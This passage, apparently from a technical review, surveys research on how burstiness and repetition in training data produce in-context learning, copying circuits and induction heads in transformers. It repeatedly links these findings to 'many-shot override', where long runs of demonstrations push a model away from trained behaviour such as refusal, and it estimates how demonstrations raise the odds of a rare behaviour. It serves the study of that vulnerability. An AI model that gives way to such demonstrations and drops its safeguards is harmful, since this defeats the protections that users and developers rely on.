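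The exponent can change too. Suppose 1% of documents repeat one word forever and the others have s = 1. In an ordinary document, the chance that a run breaks after n occurrences is about 1/n. The chance that a document with such a run is ordinary also falls in proportion to 1/n once n is well above 100. The NLL therefore falls as 1/n², so the rule that burstiness does not change the exponent depends on all documents having the same s.

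Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyzed a much broader class of models. The models train on many tasks, each of which generates a sequence, and a distribution π describes how common each task is. They separated two sources of error: identifying the task from the context, and learning from a limited number of tasks.

For an ideal Bayesian predictor that has seen T examples of a task θ*, their upper bound on the first error is, apart from terms that hardly depend on π, proportional to

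log(1/π(θ*))/T

The time needed to identify a task increases only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity. A heavy-tailed π speeds up identification of unusual tasks by giving them a higher probability. Its tails describe the spread of tasks rather than the spacing of words, but a small s has a similar effect. For a word with p = 0.001, the chance that it makes up over 90% of a document is about 1 in 10,000 when s = 1 and 1 in 10^999 when s = 1,000. The natural logarithms of 10,000 and 10^999 are about 9 and 2,300.

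The second error works in the opposite direction. Azizian and Hasan bounded the gap between a model's error on its training tasks and its error on new ones. Their bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks. It grows when earlier items in a sequence strongly influence later ones, and heavy tails make large failures more likely.

They tested these predictions by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three kinds of numerical data:

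- **Linear regression:** the network saw up to 64 pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule.
- **Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes:** it predicted the next step of a random path that tends to return to its mean.
- **Volterra equations:** it predicted random paths in which the distant past can still affect the present.

In the regression experiment, the pretraining distributions had equal variance but different tails, and the test tasks were shifted away from the center by varying amounts. With unlimited training tasks, the light-tailed distribution worked best for small shifts and the heavy-tailed ones for large shifts. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage. Heavy tails also worked better for large shifts in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck experiment, which was run only with unlimited tasks. In the Volterra experiment, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000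 to 500 tripled the error when dependence on the past was strong and hardly changed it when dependence was weak.

The trade-off suggests that more varied documents would help a model pick up an unusual pattern from its prompt, if the model had enough data to learn from. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments used text. They also measured prediction error, not which task the network had identified.

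### Whether a trained network reaches the optimum

The formula describes the best possible predictor, which training may not produce. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could compute the best predictor numerically. In one experiment, each of 64 symbols had its own probabilities for the next symbol, except at "depth" zero, where the probabilities were the same after every symbol. At greater depths, they were concentrated on fewer possible next symbols.

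To measure the value of copying, Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordered sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn how often symbols occur but not which symbols follow which. They tested both on ordered sequences. At depth zero, the network trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse than the other. At depth three, after 64 symbols, it did better by 0.263 bits per symbol, close to the 0.262 that theory predicted. The largest network in the study had 26 million weights, and Feder and Urbanke expect the match with theory to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources.

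Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, found a way to measure the prior a network has learned. They had the network continue a sequence many times and recorded the frequency of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these frequencies gives the prior when the network starts from an empty prompt, and the posterior, which is the prior updated on the prompt, when it starts from a given one. A network trained on coins of every bias reproduced both closely.

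Other networks in the study trained on a fixed set of M tasks. The best predictor for this training data assumes that every new sequence comes from one of those tasks. Networks trained on few tasks behaved this way, but networks trained on many behaved as if any task were possible. At intermediate values of M, they first generalized and later specialized. The effective prior therefore depends on the number of tasks, the length of training, and the statistics of the data. In principle, the same method could measure the s that a language model has learned, but Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether it works on large language models.

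### The dispute over Bayesian accounts

Many researchers have described in-context learning in large language models as approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this using the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips, predicts the probability of heads, then generates 25 more flips itself and predicts again. Its own flips contain no new information about the coin, so the new prediction, averaged over many continuations, should equal the old one. Any Bayesian predictor that treats the flips as exchangeable has this property.

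Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most results fell within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, they deviated more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with more data than it should have. Falck and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis was false.

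The test rules out exact Bayesian inference for exchangeable data, but exchangeability is a poor assumption for a model trained on text. Even a perfect predictor could fail the test if recent words matter more than earlier ones in the text it predicts. Small errors also add up over a long continuation, which is why Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short ones.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that reordering examples changes a model's predictions and asked how much this worsens them. They compared the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, to Bayesian predictions for random symbols. After 256 binary symbols, the models' excess loss was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction. But with that many symbols, the observed frequencies give almost the same predictions as Bayes' rule, so shorter sequences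 are more informative. After four symbols, the smaller model's predictions, averaged over different orderings, were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies.

Chlon and colleagues also traced much of the order sensitivity to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position for a transformer. Small transformers trained without it gave the same prediction for every ordering, to within rounding error. The scores support approximate Bayesian behavior but reveal little about rare outcomes, because the researchers mixed each prediction with a uniform guess weighted at 1% before scoring it. This kept the probability of any binary outcome from falling below 0.5%, while many-shot override may start from much lower probabilities.

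Gupta and colleagues also got mixed results. All their models initially favored heads. Telling a base model the coin's bias in words made little difference, and it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Three example flips improved the predictions substantially, but even 100 did not fully correct them. In *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models stayed too close to even odds, as they would if s were too large. Larger models often moved too close to 0 or 1, even when the coin's bias was only 25% or 75%. No value of s can produce such predictions, because the formula always gives a result between the prior and the observed frequency.

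Burstiness could still teach models to follow their context without making them exact Bayesians. This explanation only requires that models trained on burstier text give more weight to context. None of these tests on large language models varied the training text, so they can't show where that weight comes from.

### From words to conduct

The formula describes a recurring word, but in a many-shot prompt the questions and answers all differ, and only the way of answering recurs. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) applies the same formula to labels, treating s as a "prior sample size". In its example, three demonstrations with swapped labels almost reverse the model's original preference. This shows the effect of a small s, but the example's prior is an illustrative choice. For a behavior such as refusal, s would have to be estimated from measurements, for example by fitting a Bayesian scaling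 law to a model's responses.

If the formula did apply to conduct, making a behavior rarer would offer little protection against a long run of demonstrations. With s = 1, lowering p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million still leaves the behavior with a probability of 0.98 after 64 demonstrations. Raising s to 1,000 would reduce that probability to about 0.06.

Whether evidence carries over from one question to the next depends on what training documents have in common. Feder and Urbanke tested a simple version of this by looking at predictions made just after a symbol first appeared, when the sequence contained no example of what follows it. In one class of sources, certain successors were more likely after every symbol, but which ones was unknown. Networks trained on this class used what had followed other symbols, and in one setting their predictions were 0.79 bits better than a uniform guess.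 Networks trained on sources without this shared pattern predicted almost uniformly. By analogy, a model would extend a way of answering to a new question if behavior in its training documents tended to stay the same throughout, as in an interview whose subject dodges every question.

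## Experiments that vary burstiness in training data

To test whether clustered data make a network follow its context, researchers have to train several networks on data that differ in burstiness and as little else as possible. Doing this with a full pretraining corpus would be very expensive, so most have used small networks and artificial sequences. Chan and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2022, and later groups have largely kept their design.

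### Handwritten characters in place of words

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each character handwritten by 20 people. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, which the network has to label. Every character keeps the same label throughout training, much as a word mostly keeps its meaning.

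In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight context images. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the images are all chosen at random. With 1,600 characters, the query's character has about a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in the context. The burstiness of the training data is the share of sequences that are bursty.

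There are two ways to solve a bursty sequence. The network can find a matching image in the context and copy its label, or it can recall the label from its weights. Both give the same answer, so the training data do not show which of them the network has learned. That takes separate tests, in which the context and the weights no longer agree. Suppose that training paired character X with label 23 and character Y with label 24, and that P and Q are new characters:

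| Test | Context | Query | Answer from the context | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New characters** | P labeled 0, Q labeled 1 | P | 0 | none |
| **Absent character** | other characters with their usual labels | X | none | 23 |
| **Reassigned labels** | X labeled 0, Y labeled 1 | X | 0 | 23 |
| **Flipped labels** | X labeled 24, Y labeled 23 | X | 24 | 23 |

Chan and colleagues relied mainly on the tests with new and absent characters described earlier. They put the test with reassigned labels in an appendix and did not use flipped labels, which came from later work.

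### What strengthens learning from context

As the share of bursty training sequences rose, the networks did better on new characters and worse on characters absent from the context. Chan and colleagues then held that share at 90% and changed other properties of the data.

Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Each character appears less often when there are more of them, but this doesn't fully explain the change. The network with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorize their labels even after each character had appeared the same number of times. Rotating and mirroring the images raised the number of characters to 12,800 and improved in-context learning again. Part of this last gain may have come from characters such as "O" that look the same in a mirror, because the network saw the same shape with more than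 one label.

In another experiment, giving each character several possible labels strengthened in-context learning in its own right. A character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within one, much as "bank" tends to keep one meaning within a document. If a character has ten equally likely labels, a network that uses only its weights cannot get its NLL below ln 10, or about 2.3, while copying from a bursty context can bring it close to zero. Training on such data therefore favors following the context, even when the network has learned the character well.

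More variation in the images of each character also generally led to more in-context learning. Some networks saw a single drawing of each character, others saw that drawing with random noise, and others saw all 20 drawings. The result surprised the researchers because variation makes images harder to match, but the variation apparently interfered with memorizing even more than with matching.

Whether bursty data led to in-context learning also depended on the type of network. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time, on the same bursty data. They tried 15 combinations of training settings for each version, but none of the networks did better than chance on new characters.

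### Common and rare characters

In the experiments so far, every character was equally common, and networks that were good at in-context learning were poor at in-weights learning. Large language models are good at both. Chan and colleagues suspected that this is because some words are much more common than others, so they made the frequency of each character proportional to 1/rank^α. The exponent α is 0 when all characters are equally common and 1 under Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow.

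With 12,800 characters, the ten most common ones make up less than 0.1% of the data when α is 0, about 29% when it is 1 and about 94% when it is 2. As α rose, the networks memorized the ten most common characters better and lost their ability to learn new ones from context. When α was near 1, they did well at both. They did not memorize the rare characters at any value of α.

The match with natural language is striking but could be a coincidence. Chan and colleagues point out that the best exponent may depend on the training setup. The experiment does show that skew and burstiness have different effects. Burstiness makes the context useful, while skew determines which items appear often enough for the network to memorize.

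### Whether the tests measure override

Many-shot override requires a network to follow the context even when it conflicts with training, not just to be able to use context. The test with new characters mostly measures the ability to use context, because the weights hold no label for those characters. The test does conflict slightly with training, where labels 0 and 1 belonged to other characters, and Chan and colleagues note that this makes the test harder. But the network doesn't have to give up an answer it learned for the character in the query.

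The appendix test with reassigned labels comes closer to testing override, because the context gives familiar characters labels that contradict training. The results followed the same pattern as for new characters, with slightly higher accuracy. But the scoring compares only the two labels in the context, so the test shows that networks can pick up new labels for familiar characters, not that they would answer with them. Suppose the context gives label 0 to a character whose trained label is 23, and the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to label 23, 0.015 to label 0 and 0.005 to label 1. The network would answer 23, but the test would score the trial as correct because label 0 is more probable than label 1.

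Chan and colleagues also rescored their in-context tests with every label allowed. Most of the patterns stayed the same, but the networks trained with α = 1, which had combined both kinds of learning, scored relatively low because they gave labels from the context less often. The same networks did very well when the scoring allowed only the two labels in the context, so they were able to learn from it. Their training data were the closest to language in skew.

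### The preference for context can fade

Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, while Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million. With 32 sequences per step and 1,600 characters, each character was the query about a million times over the longest run. The researchers tested in-context learning on familiar characters with reassigned labels, again scoring only the two labels in the context. In-context learning rose, peaked and then disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that in-context learning had disappeared.

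Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning decline in networks trained on less bursty data. That decline was easier to explain, because copying can't solve a sequence when the query's character is missing from the context. In the longer runs, every training sequence was bursty and copying always worked, but in-context learning still faded. Even completely bursty data therefore do not guarantee that a network will keep using the context.

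Singh and colleagues looked for data properties that made in-context learning last longer. Increasing either the number of characters or the number of drawings per character raised its peak, but more characters slowed the decline that followed, while more drawings per character sped it up. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, in-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. A frequency exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the fall, while an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning.

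Making the network deeper had no consistent effect, but making it wider helped. Singh and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of learning compete for space inside the network. Penalizing large weights, a common training technique, removed the decline over the period they tested but left the networks with little or no in-weights learning. The decline returned when the penalty was too large.

To get closer to language, the researchers replaced the images with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside Meta's LLaMA models. Each class was a cluster of similar tokens. In-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner than with images. The sequences were still pairs of items and labels, though, so the result doesn't show that language models lose in-context learning when they train for longer.

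#### A direct test of override

Singh and colleagues report the test with flipped labels in an appendix. The context shows two familiar characters four times each, with their labels swapped. A network that relies on the context gives the swapped label, while one that relies on its weights gives the original.

With 1,600 characters in training, the networks followed the context less than half the time at every stage. With 12,800, they followed it more than half the time for a while, and then less often. All the training sequences were bursty in both cases, so the difference came from the number of characters, and therefore from how often each one appeared.

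The test also showed that the networks with 12,800 characters still learned new labels from the context as well as before, but were less likely to use them when they contradicted training. Their score with flipped labels was already falling, while their score with reassigned labels showed no decline. These runs were shorter than the main ones and used a fixed image encoder, so the timing may differ in other setups.

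### How copying and memory interact

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a much smaller network to see what replaces copying when it fades. The network had two layers and was trained on 12,800 characters. Each sequence contained two labeled images before the query, one of which showed the query's character.

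The replacement used both the context and the network's weights. In one test, the query's trained label appeared in the context, but next to an image of the wrong character. Late in training, the network picked this label over the other one in the context 98.7% of the time. When the label was missing from the context, the network produced it only 0.08% of the time. The network had come to use the context as a list of possible answers and its weights to choose among them, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. A network can thus depend heavily on its context and still follow its weights when the two conflict.

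Early in training, the network almost always followed flipped labels. It shifted gradually, with both strategies present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and by the end it almost always gave the original labels. As in the 2023 experiments, copying was weaker with fewer characters. With 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, copying never appeared.

#### Competition and cooperation

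The two strategies share the network's second layer, which copies a label from the context to the output. Its attention heads are induction heads, which the next section explains. The strategies compete for the first layer, which links each label to the image before it for copying but processes each label by itself for the mixed strategy. Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into networks from earlier stages. After the initial learning period, this hardly changed the behavior at each stage, so the switch between strategies must have come from the first layer.

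Sharing also helps copying develop. In one experiment, the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could succeed only by copying, and it learned very slowly. When the researchers gave it the trained second layer from the ordinary run, it learned to copy quickly. Copying had therefore developed more easily when the network could also solve the task from memory.

The order of training mattered too. Singh and colleagues first trained a network on sequences that only the mixed strategy could solve, then switched to bursty data. The network learned to copy for a while if the switch came early, but never did if the mixed strategy had already fully formed, although copying would have worked just as well. If language models behave similarly, burstiness early in pretraining would have a different effect from the same burstiness later.

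#### A small mathematical model

Singh and colleagues reproduced this behavior with four vectors, a, b, c and d, that start at random values. Training adjusts them to lower the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ forms every product of the vectors' entries. The double bars measure the size of the result. Copying needs a, b and c, while the mixed strategy needs d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer, and a and d represent the two competing uses of the first. The last term, whose strength is set by α, penalizes keeping both a and d. (This α is unrelated to the frequency exponent.)

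The number μ is the error that remains even when copying works as well as it can. If μ is 0, perfect copying makes the product zero, which leaves nothing for further learning to reduce. If μ is positive, only the mixed strategy can bring the product to zero. Singh and colleagues also made d eight times as long as a, so d takes longer to learn. Copying appears first whether μ is 0 or 0.1. It stays when μ is 0, but when μ is 0.1, d later catches up and drives a back to zero.

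According to the model, copying should last if it leaves no error. The researchers suspected that the error came from matching two different drawings of the same character, so they put an exact copy of the query image in the context. Copying then persisted, and the network continued to follow flipped labels. Copying also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network with longer sequences.

A repeated word in text usually consists of exactly the same tokens, while two drawings of the same character differ, so text may be closer to the experiments in which copying lasted. In a many-shot prompt, however, only the way of answering repeats, which is more like a new drawing of the same character than an exact copy.

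### Does learnability matter more than burstiness?

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, argue that whether a network answers from context or from its weights depends on how well it can learn to do each, and that burstiness matters only because it affects this. Bryan Chan, the first author, is a different person from Stephanie Chan, the first author of the 2022 experiments.

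Their model combines two predictors. One, g, uses only the query x and stores a separate prediction for each possible query. The other, h, uses the labels in the context and gives more weight to those whose items resemble the query. The combined prediction for an input x̃, which consists of the context and the query, is

f(x̃) = α(x̃) · g(x) + (1 − α(x̃)) · h(x̃)

Here α(x̃) is the weight on memory, between 0 and 1. Ideally it is 1 wherever g has the lower expected error and 0 elsewhere. These errors aren't known in advance, but Bryan Chan and colleagues proved that a simple training procedure can come close to the best choice by comparing the predictors' losses on each new example.

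Memory improves with practice. If there are C possible labels and the network has seen a query N times, the excess loss of a good memory-based predictor is at most about

(C − 1)/2 · ln N / N

The context predictor doesn't improve in the same way, because irrelevant labels in the context always get some weight. If k of the L labels in the context are irrelevant, its loss is at least

k(1 − εC)/(k + (L − k) · e^(2√B)) + ε(C − 1)

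B limits how sharply the predictor can focus on the most similar items, and ε is a small probability it gives to every label. For example, with L = 8, C = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, this minimum is about 0.19 when there are three relevant labels. Memory reaches that level after about 120 examples of the same query, ignoring smaller terms. With one relevant label, the minimum is about 0.49, and memory reaches it after about 35 examples. More repetition in the context therefore delays the switch to memory but doesn't prevent it.

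This conclusion depends on B. If the predictor can focus sharply enough, the minimum almost disappears, and memory no longer has a clear advantage. Exact copies might have helped in Singh and colleagues' experiments for a related reason, because they make the right item easier to pick out.

#### Evidence for this explanation

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data with five common and five rare classes. To test override, they shifted the labels so that the context contradicted what the network had learned. Networks trained on few examples followed the context, but with more training examples they switched to following their weights. The switch came sooner for the common classes, so networks trained on an intermediate number of examples used their weights for common classes and the context for rare ones.

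The timing of the shift away from copying broadly fitted the theory. The researchers trained a memory-based comparison network on contexts that never helped and a context-based one on contexts that always did. The main network stopped copying at about the point where the memory-based network became as accurate as the context-based one. When the items were so noisy that memory stayed unreliable, the main network never stopped copying. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made copying last longer, but it still faded.

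Learnability explains several results that burstiness alone does not. Adding more characters, more labels per character or more variation between drawings makes memorizing harder, and each of these changes strengthened in-context learning. Learnability also explains why networks with the same fully bursty data could respond differently to flipped labels. It explains less when context and memory can solve the task equally well. Bryan Chan and colleagues found cases in which copying persisted under those conditions, but did not settle why it fades in others.

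The experiments also leave open the possibility that burstiness is important. In the 2022 design, adding bursty sequences makes the context more useful and reduces the number of sequences that require memory. The effect of adding them could come from either change. Separating the two would require data in which how often items recur in the context varies but the labels stay equally easy to memorize.

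#### A language model that learned eight addresses

Bryan Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. One answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Half of the names and cities were real and half were invented. After training, the model correctly answered all the questions with real names and cities and about half of those with invented ones.

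The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the person lived somewhere else, such as an imaginary city called Kjheergg. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt. Learning the fact more firmly through fine-tuning made the model rely less on the prompt. It sometimes gave the memorized city, and even when it didn't, it assigned that city a higher probability than the original model had.

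This small experiment is the only one in the paper on a language model. It used eight facts and one contradicting sentence at a time, and it did not vary the pretraining text. It shows that in-weights learning can reduce deference, but not how much of that deference came from burstiness. It also did not test whether a hundred contradicting examples would have restored the original behavior.

### How much repetition, and how exact?

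Bratulić and colleagues separately varied how often the query's character repeated and how exact the repeats were. They used the same kind of image sequences, 90% of them bursty and 10% non-bursty. In the bursty contexts, the character appeared either once or three times, and its images were either different drawings or exact copies of the query image.

Three appearances worked better than one when the drawings were different. Exact copies worked better still, and the networks kept their in-context learning for longer, even with a single exact copy. On photographs of objects and textures, which vary much more than handwritten characters, the networks learned from context only when the training data contained exact copies.

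Bratulić and colleagues found that the exactness of a repetition can matter more than the number of repetitions. They conclude that burstiness is not essential, but they use the word to mean several appearances of a class in one context. Under the definition given earlier, a single copy that appears far more often than chance predicts is also burstiness.

Exact copies did not always prevent the decline. In a smaller, three-layer network, in-context learning was strong at first but faded as in-weights learning improved. Copying lasted in the 2025 experiments of Singh and colleagues, but all of their training sequences were bursty. The results may differ because 10% of the three-layer network's training sequences were not bursty, and it could solve those only from memory, but nobody has tested this.

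Bratulić and colleagues found exact copies in natural text sampled from Wikipedia and two collections of web pages. Within windows of 2,048 tokens, they found many repeats even of runs 20 tokens long, though the rates differed considerably between types of text. In a Wikipedia list of centaurs, for example, entry after entry says that the centaur fought against the Lapiths at Pirithous' wedding. The names change while the pattern stays the same, so the list resembles a series of demonstrations more than an ordinary repeated word does.

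#### Training data that reward override

Bratulić and colleagues also tested how difficulty affects in-context learning. With 200 to 600 characters, in-context learning was weak or unstable. With 1,000, it was much stronger, although some runs still failed. When they used an image encoder that had already learned to recognize images, memorizing became easier and in-context learning did not appear.

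Bratulić and colleagues then changed the query's label at random in 20% of the training sequences. In bursty sequences, they made the same change in the context. This produced strong in-context learning with only 200 characters. They attribute the improvement to memorization becoming harder, but the change also directly rewards overriding learned labels, because in a fifth of the bursty sequences the correct label is the one in the context rather than the usual one. A network that used only its weights could not get its average NLL below about 1.6 on these data, while one that copied the label from the context could get it close to zero.

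Some documents in natural text also depart consistently from ordinary usage, such as a story in which a familiar name belongs to someone else. A model might learn more about deference from these than from documents that repeat words in their usual sense. The experiments do not settle this, because Bratulić and colleagues tested their networks on new classes, not flipped labels.

Networks also had to classify recordings of brain activity, which are very noisy, from three datasets that they had not trained on. Chance level was 33%. Burstiness alone gave accuracies of 33% to 34%. Adding changed labels raised them to between 35% and 39%, and adding exact copies as well raised them to between 38% and 48%. These modest gains show that results from neat handwritten characters do not automatically carry over to messier data.

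### Contrast between relevant and irrelevant examples

A network that always sees helpful examples may learn to copy without checking whether they are relevant. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied this in four open language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on translation, database queries and a task that turns requests into structured commands. Each training prompt contained up to five worked examples, which the researchers chose in one of three ways:

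- **Random examples** had no particular connection to the new input.
- **Similar examples** were the closest matches in the training data.
- **Contrasting examples** came from a mixture of random contexts, similar contexts, and contexts with one similar example among random ones. Some contexts also included a paraphrase of the input with the correct answer.

Models trained with random examples gained little from a closely related example, even when it contained the answer. On such inputs they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Models trained with similar examples made good use of close matches but were often weaker without them. Models trained with contrasting examples did well with or without close matches.

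To measure blind copying, Malu and colleagues shuffled the answers in the context so that each one belonged to the wrong input. They checked whether the model's output resembled an answer other than the one next to the most similar input. Models trained with similar examples scored higher, but a model that translates well would also score high, because the correct translation is among the shuffled answers. Better translation probably doesn't explain the difference, since the models trained with similar examples had learned less of the task in their weights.

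Malu and colleagues say that the benefit of contrast within a context does not follow from burstiness alone. But the bursty sequences in the 2022 experiments already had some contrast. They included a second character that appeared as often as the query's, so a network had to match images rather than just repeat a common label. Text has a similar mixture, since a document about Noriega also repeats other names, and a good prediction depends on which name fits the sentence.

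The consequences for many-shot override are less clear. Contrast teaches a model to ignore irrelevant examples, but the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt usually all show the same behavior, so a model that copies examples without checking their relevance could give the same answer as one that checks. Malu and colleagues used at most five examples and left longer contexts as an open question.

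## How repetition builds copying circuits

Transformers usually copy from their context using induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave these heads their standard definition and argued that they account for most in-context learning. Their group at Anthropic had found the heads in two-layer models the year before. If repeated text causes networks to develop induction heads, these heads could link burstiness to a model's tendency to follow its prompt.

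### Two layers that copy

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j up to i, a key vector kⱼ. The better the two match, the more weight the head gives to position j. Leaving out a scaling constant, that weight is

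α(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The sum covers all positions up to i, so the weights add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the vector at i.

Suppose a news story has mentioned "Manuel Noriega" and has now reached "Manuel" again. With A for "Manuel" and B for "Noriega", the sequence is A B ... A, and B is a good prediction. Two heads in different layers can produce it:

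1. A head in the first layer attends from every token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "Noriega" now also records that "Manuel" came just before.
2. A head in the second layer compares the current token, "Manuel", with these records. The match is at "Noriega", so most of the attention goes there.
3. The same head copies the identity of "Noriega" to the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

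The head in the second layer is the induction head. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that a single layer is not enough because "Noriega" and the second "Manuel" initially share no information. The procedure is the same whatever A and B are, so it also works for a name that never occurred in training.

If A has occurred several times, the head can spread its attention over the tokens that came right after each occurrence. Its output then reflects how often each token followed A, which is the c/n part of the formula for the best prediction in bursty text. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces a circuit of this kind in small trained networks.

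To find induction heads, researchers show a model a sequence of n random tokens twice in a row. The weights contain nothing that could predict random tokens, so only the first copy helps with the second. The prefix-matching score of a head is

(1/n) · Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed from i = n + 1 to 2n

Position i − n holds the earlier occurrence of the current token, and position i − n + 1 holds the token that followed it. The score is therefore the average attention the head gives to the token an induction head should copy. It is 1 for a perfect induction head and low for most other heads. Because the score measures only attention, Olsson and colleagues also required that the head raise the probability of the token it attends to.

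Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, most of the improvement on this measure came in a short period early in training, just as the induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement came. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the improvement. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, as the researchers acknowledge.

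### How much repetition the heads need

Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider asked which properties of text produce induction heads in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small versions of GPT-2, most of them with two layers and 50 million weights, on one billion tokens of English web text from a corpus called CC100. They varied the context size C, the number of tokens in a training window, from 4 to 2,048. They also varied the batch size B, the number of windows the model processes before each update of its weights, from 4 to 512. The heads appeared after about

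U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

updates. With 16 windows of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, which is less than 5% of the training run. Larger batches and windows brought the heads forward when measured in updates but delayed them when measured in tokens. The number of weights made no significant difference, even when the researchers included existing models with up to 7 billion.

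The heads did not form with windows of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain very little to copy. More than 95% of these windows had no repeated bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens, such as "Manuel Noriega", that occurs twice).

A longer window changes more than repetition, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition alone. They kept the window size fixed and selected natural windows so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated bigram. As that share rose, prefix-matching scores climbed more steeply and ended higher, but the heads did not appear significantly earlier or later. No heads formed when only 30% of windows contained a repeated bigram.

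The result on strength is clear, but the one on timing is not. The heads tended to appear earlier with more repetition (a correlation of −0.64 between repetition and time of appearance), and a real effect could easily go undetected in a handful of runs. The correlation also excludes the run in which the heads never appeared. Selecting windows avoids the broken grammar that comes from editing text, but windows without any repeated pair may differ from the rest in subject and style.

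#### Frequency and reliability

Repetition helps a copying head only if the same thing follows each time. Aoyama and colleagues therefore split burstiness into two measures. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the window. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Take this list of birds:

gull wren owl heron teal coot gull wren teal coot

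Four of the ten words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second "gull" is again followed by "wren" and the second "teal" by "coot", but the second "wren" is followed by a different word and the final "coot" by nothing, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5. Both are only rough measures of burstiness because neither subtracts the repetition expected by chance.

To vary the two separately, the researchers generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of CC100 and trained 60 models on different combinations. Heads formed when both values were high enough. The boundary ran roughly along

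reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability, the share of repeated tokens that had the same successor, mattered more than the frequency of repeats. Heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and 30% of those had the same successor. They did not form when the two percentages were swapped, although the number of repeated bigrams was the same. At a reliability of 10%, heads failed to form at any frequency.

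Aoyama and colleagues also measured real corpora, which makes it possible to compare them with this boundary. The last column below gives the reliability that the formula requires at each frequency:

| Corpus | Window | Frequency | Reliability | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| CC100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| CC100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
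| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The Pile, a mixed collection that is more repetitive than web text alone, is above the boundary at both of these window sizes. CC100 is below it at all three, yet the models trained on CC100 with windows of 64 or 1,024 tokens formed induction heads. The researchers set the two rates only in the second half of each artificial sequence, but allowing for this doesn't remove the discrepancy.

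A likely explanation is that the artificial text gave every token the same chance of repeating, whereas Church found that some words in real text repeat far more than others. Reliability also varied widely across 64-token windows of CC100, with a standard deviation of 0.09, larger than the mean. A small amount of highly repetitive text may therefore be enough to produce the heads, in which case lowering a corpus's average repetition would not prevent them.

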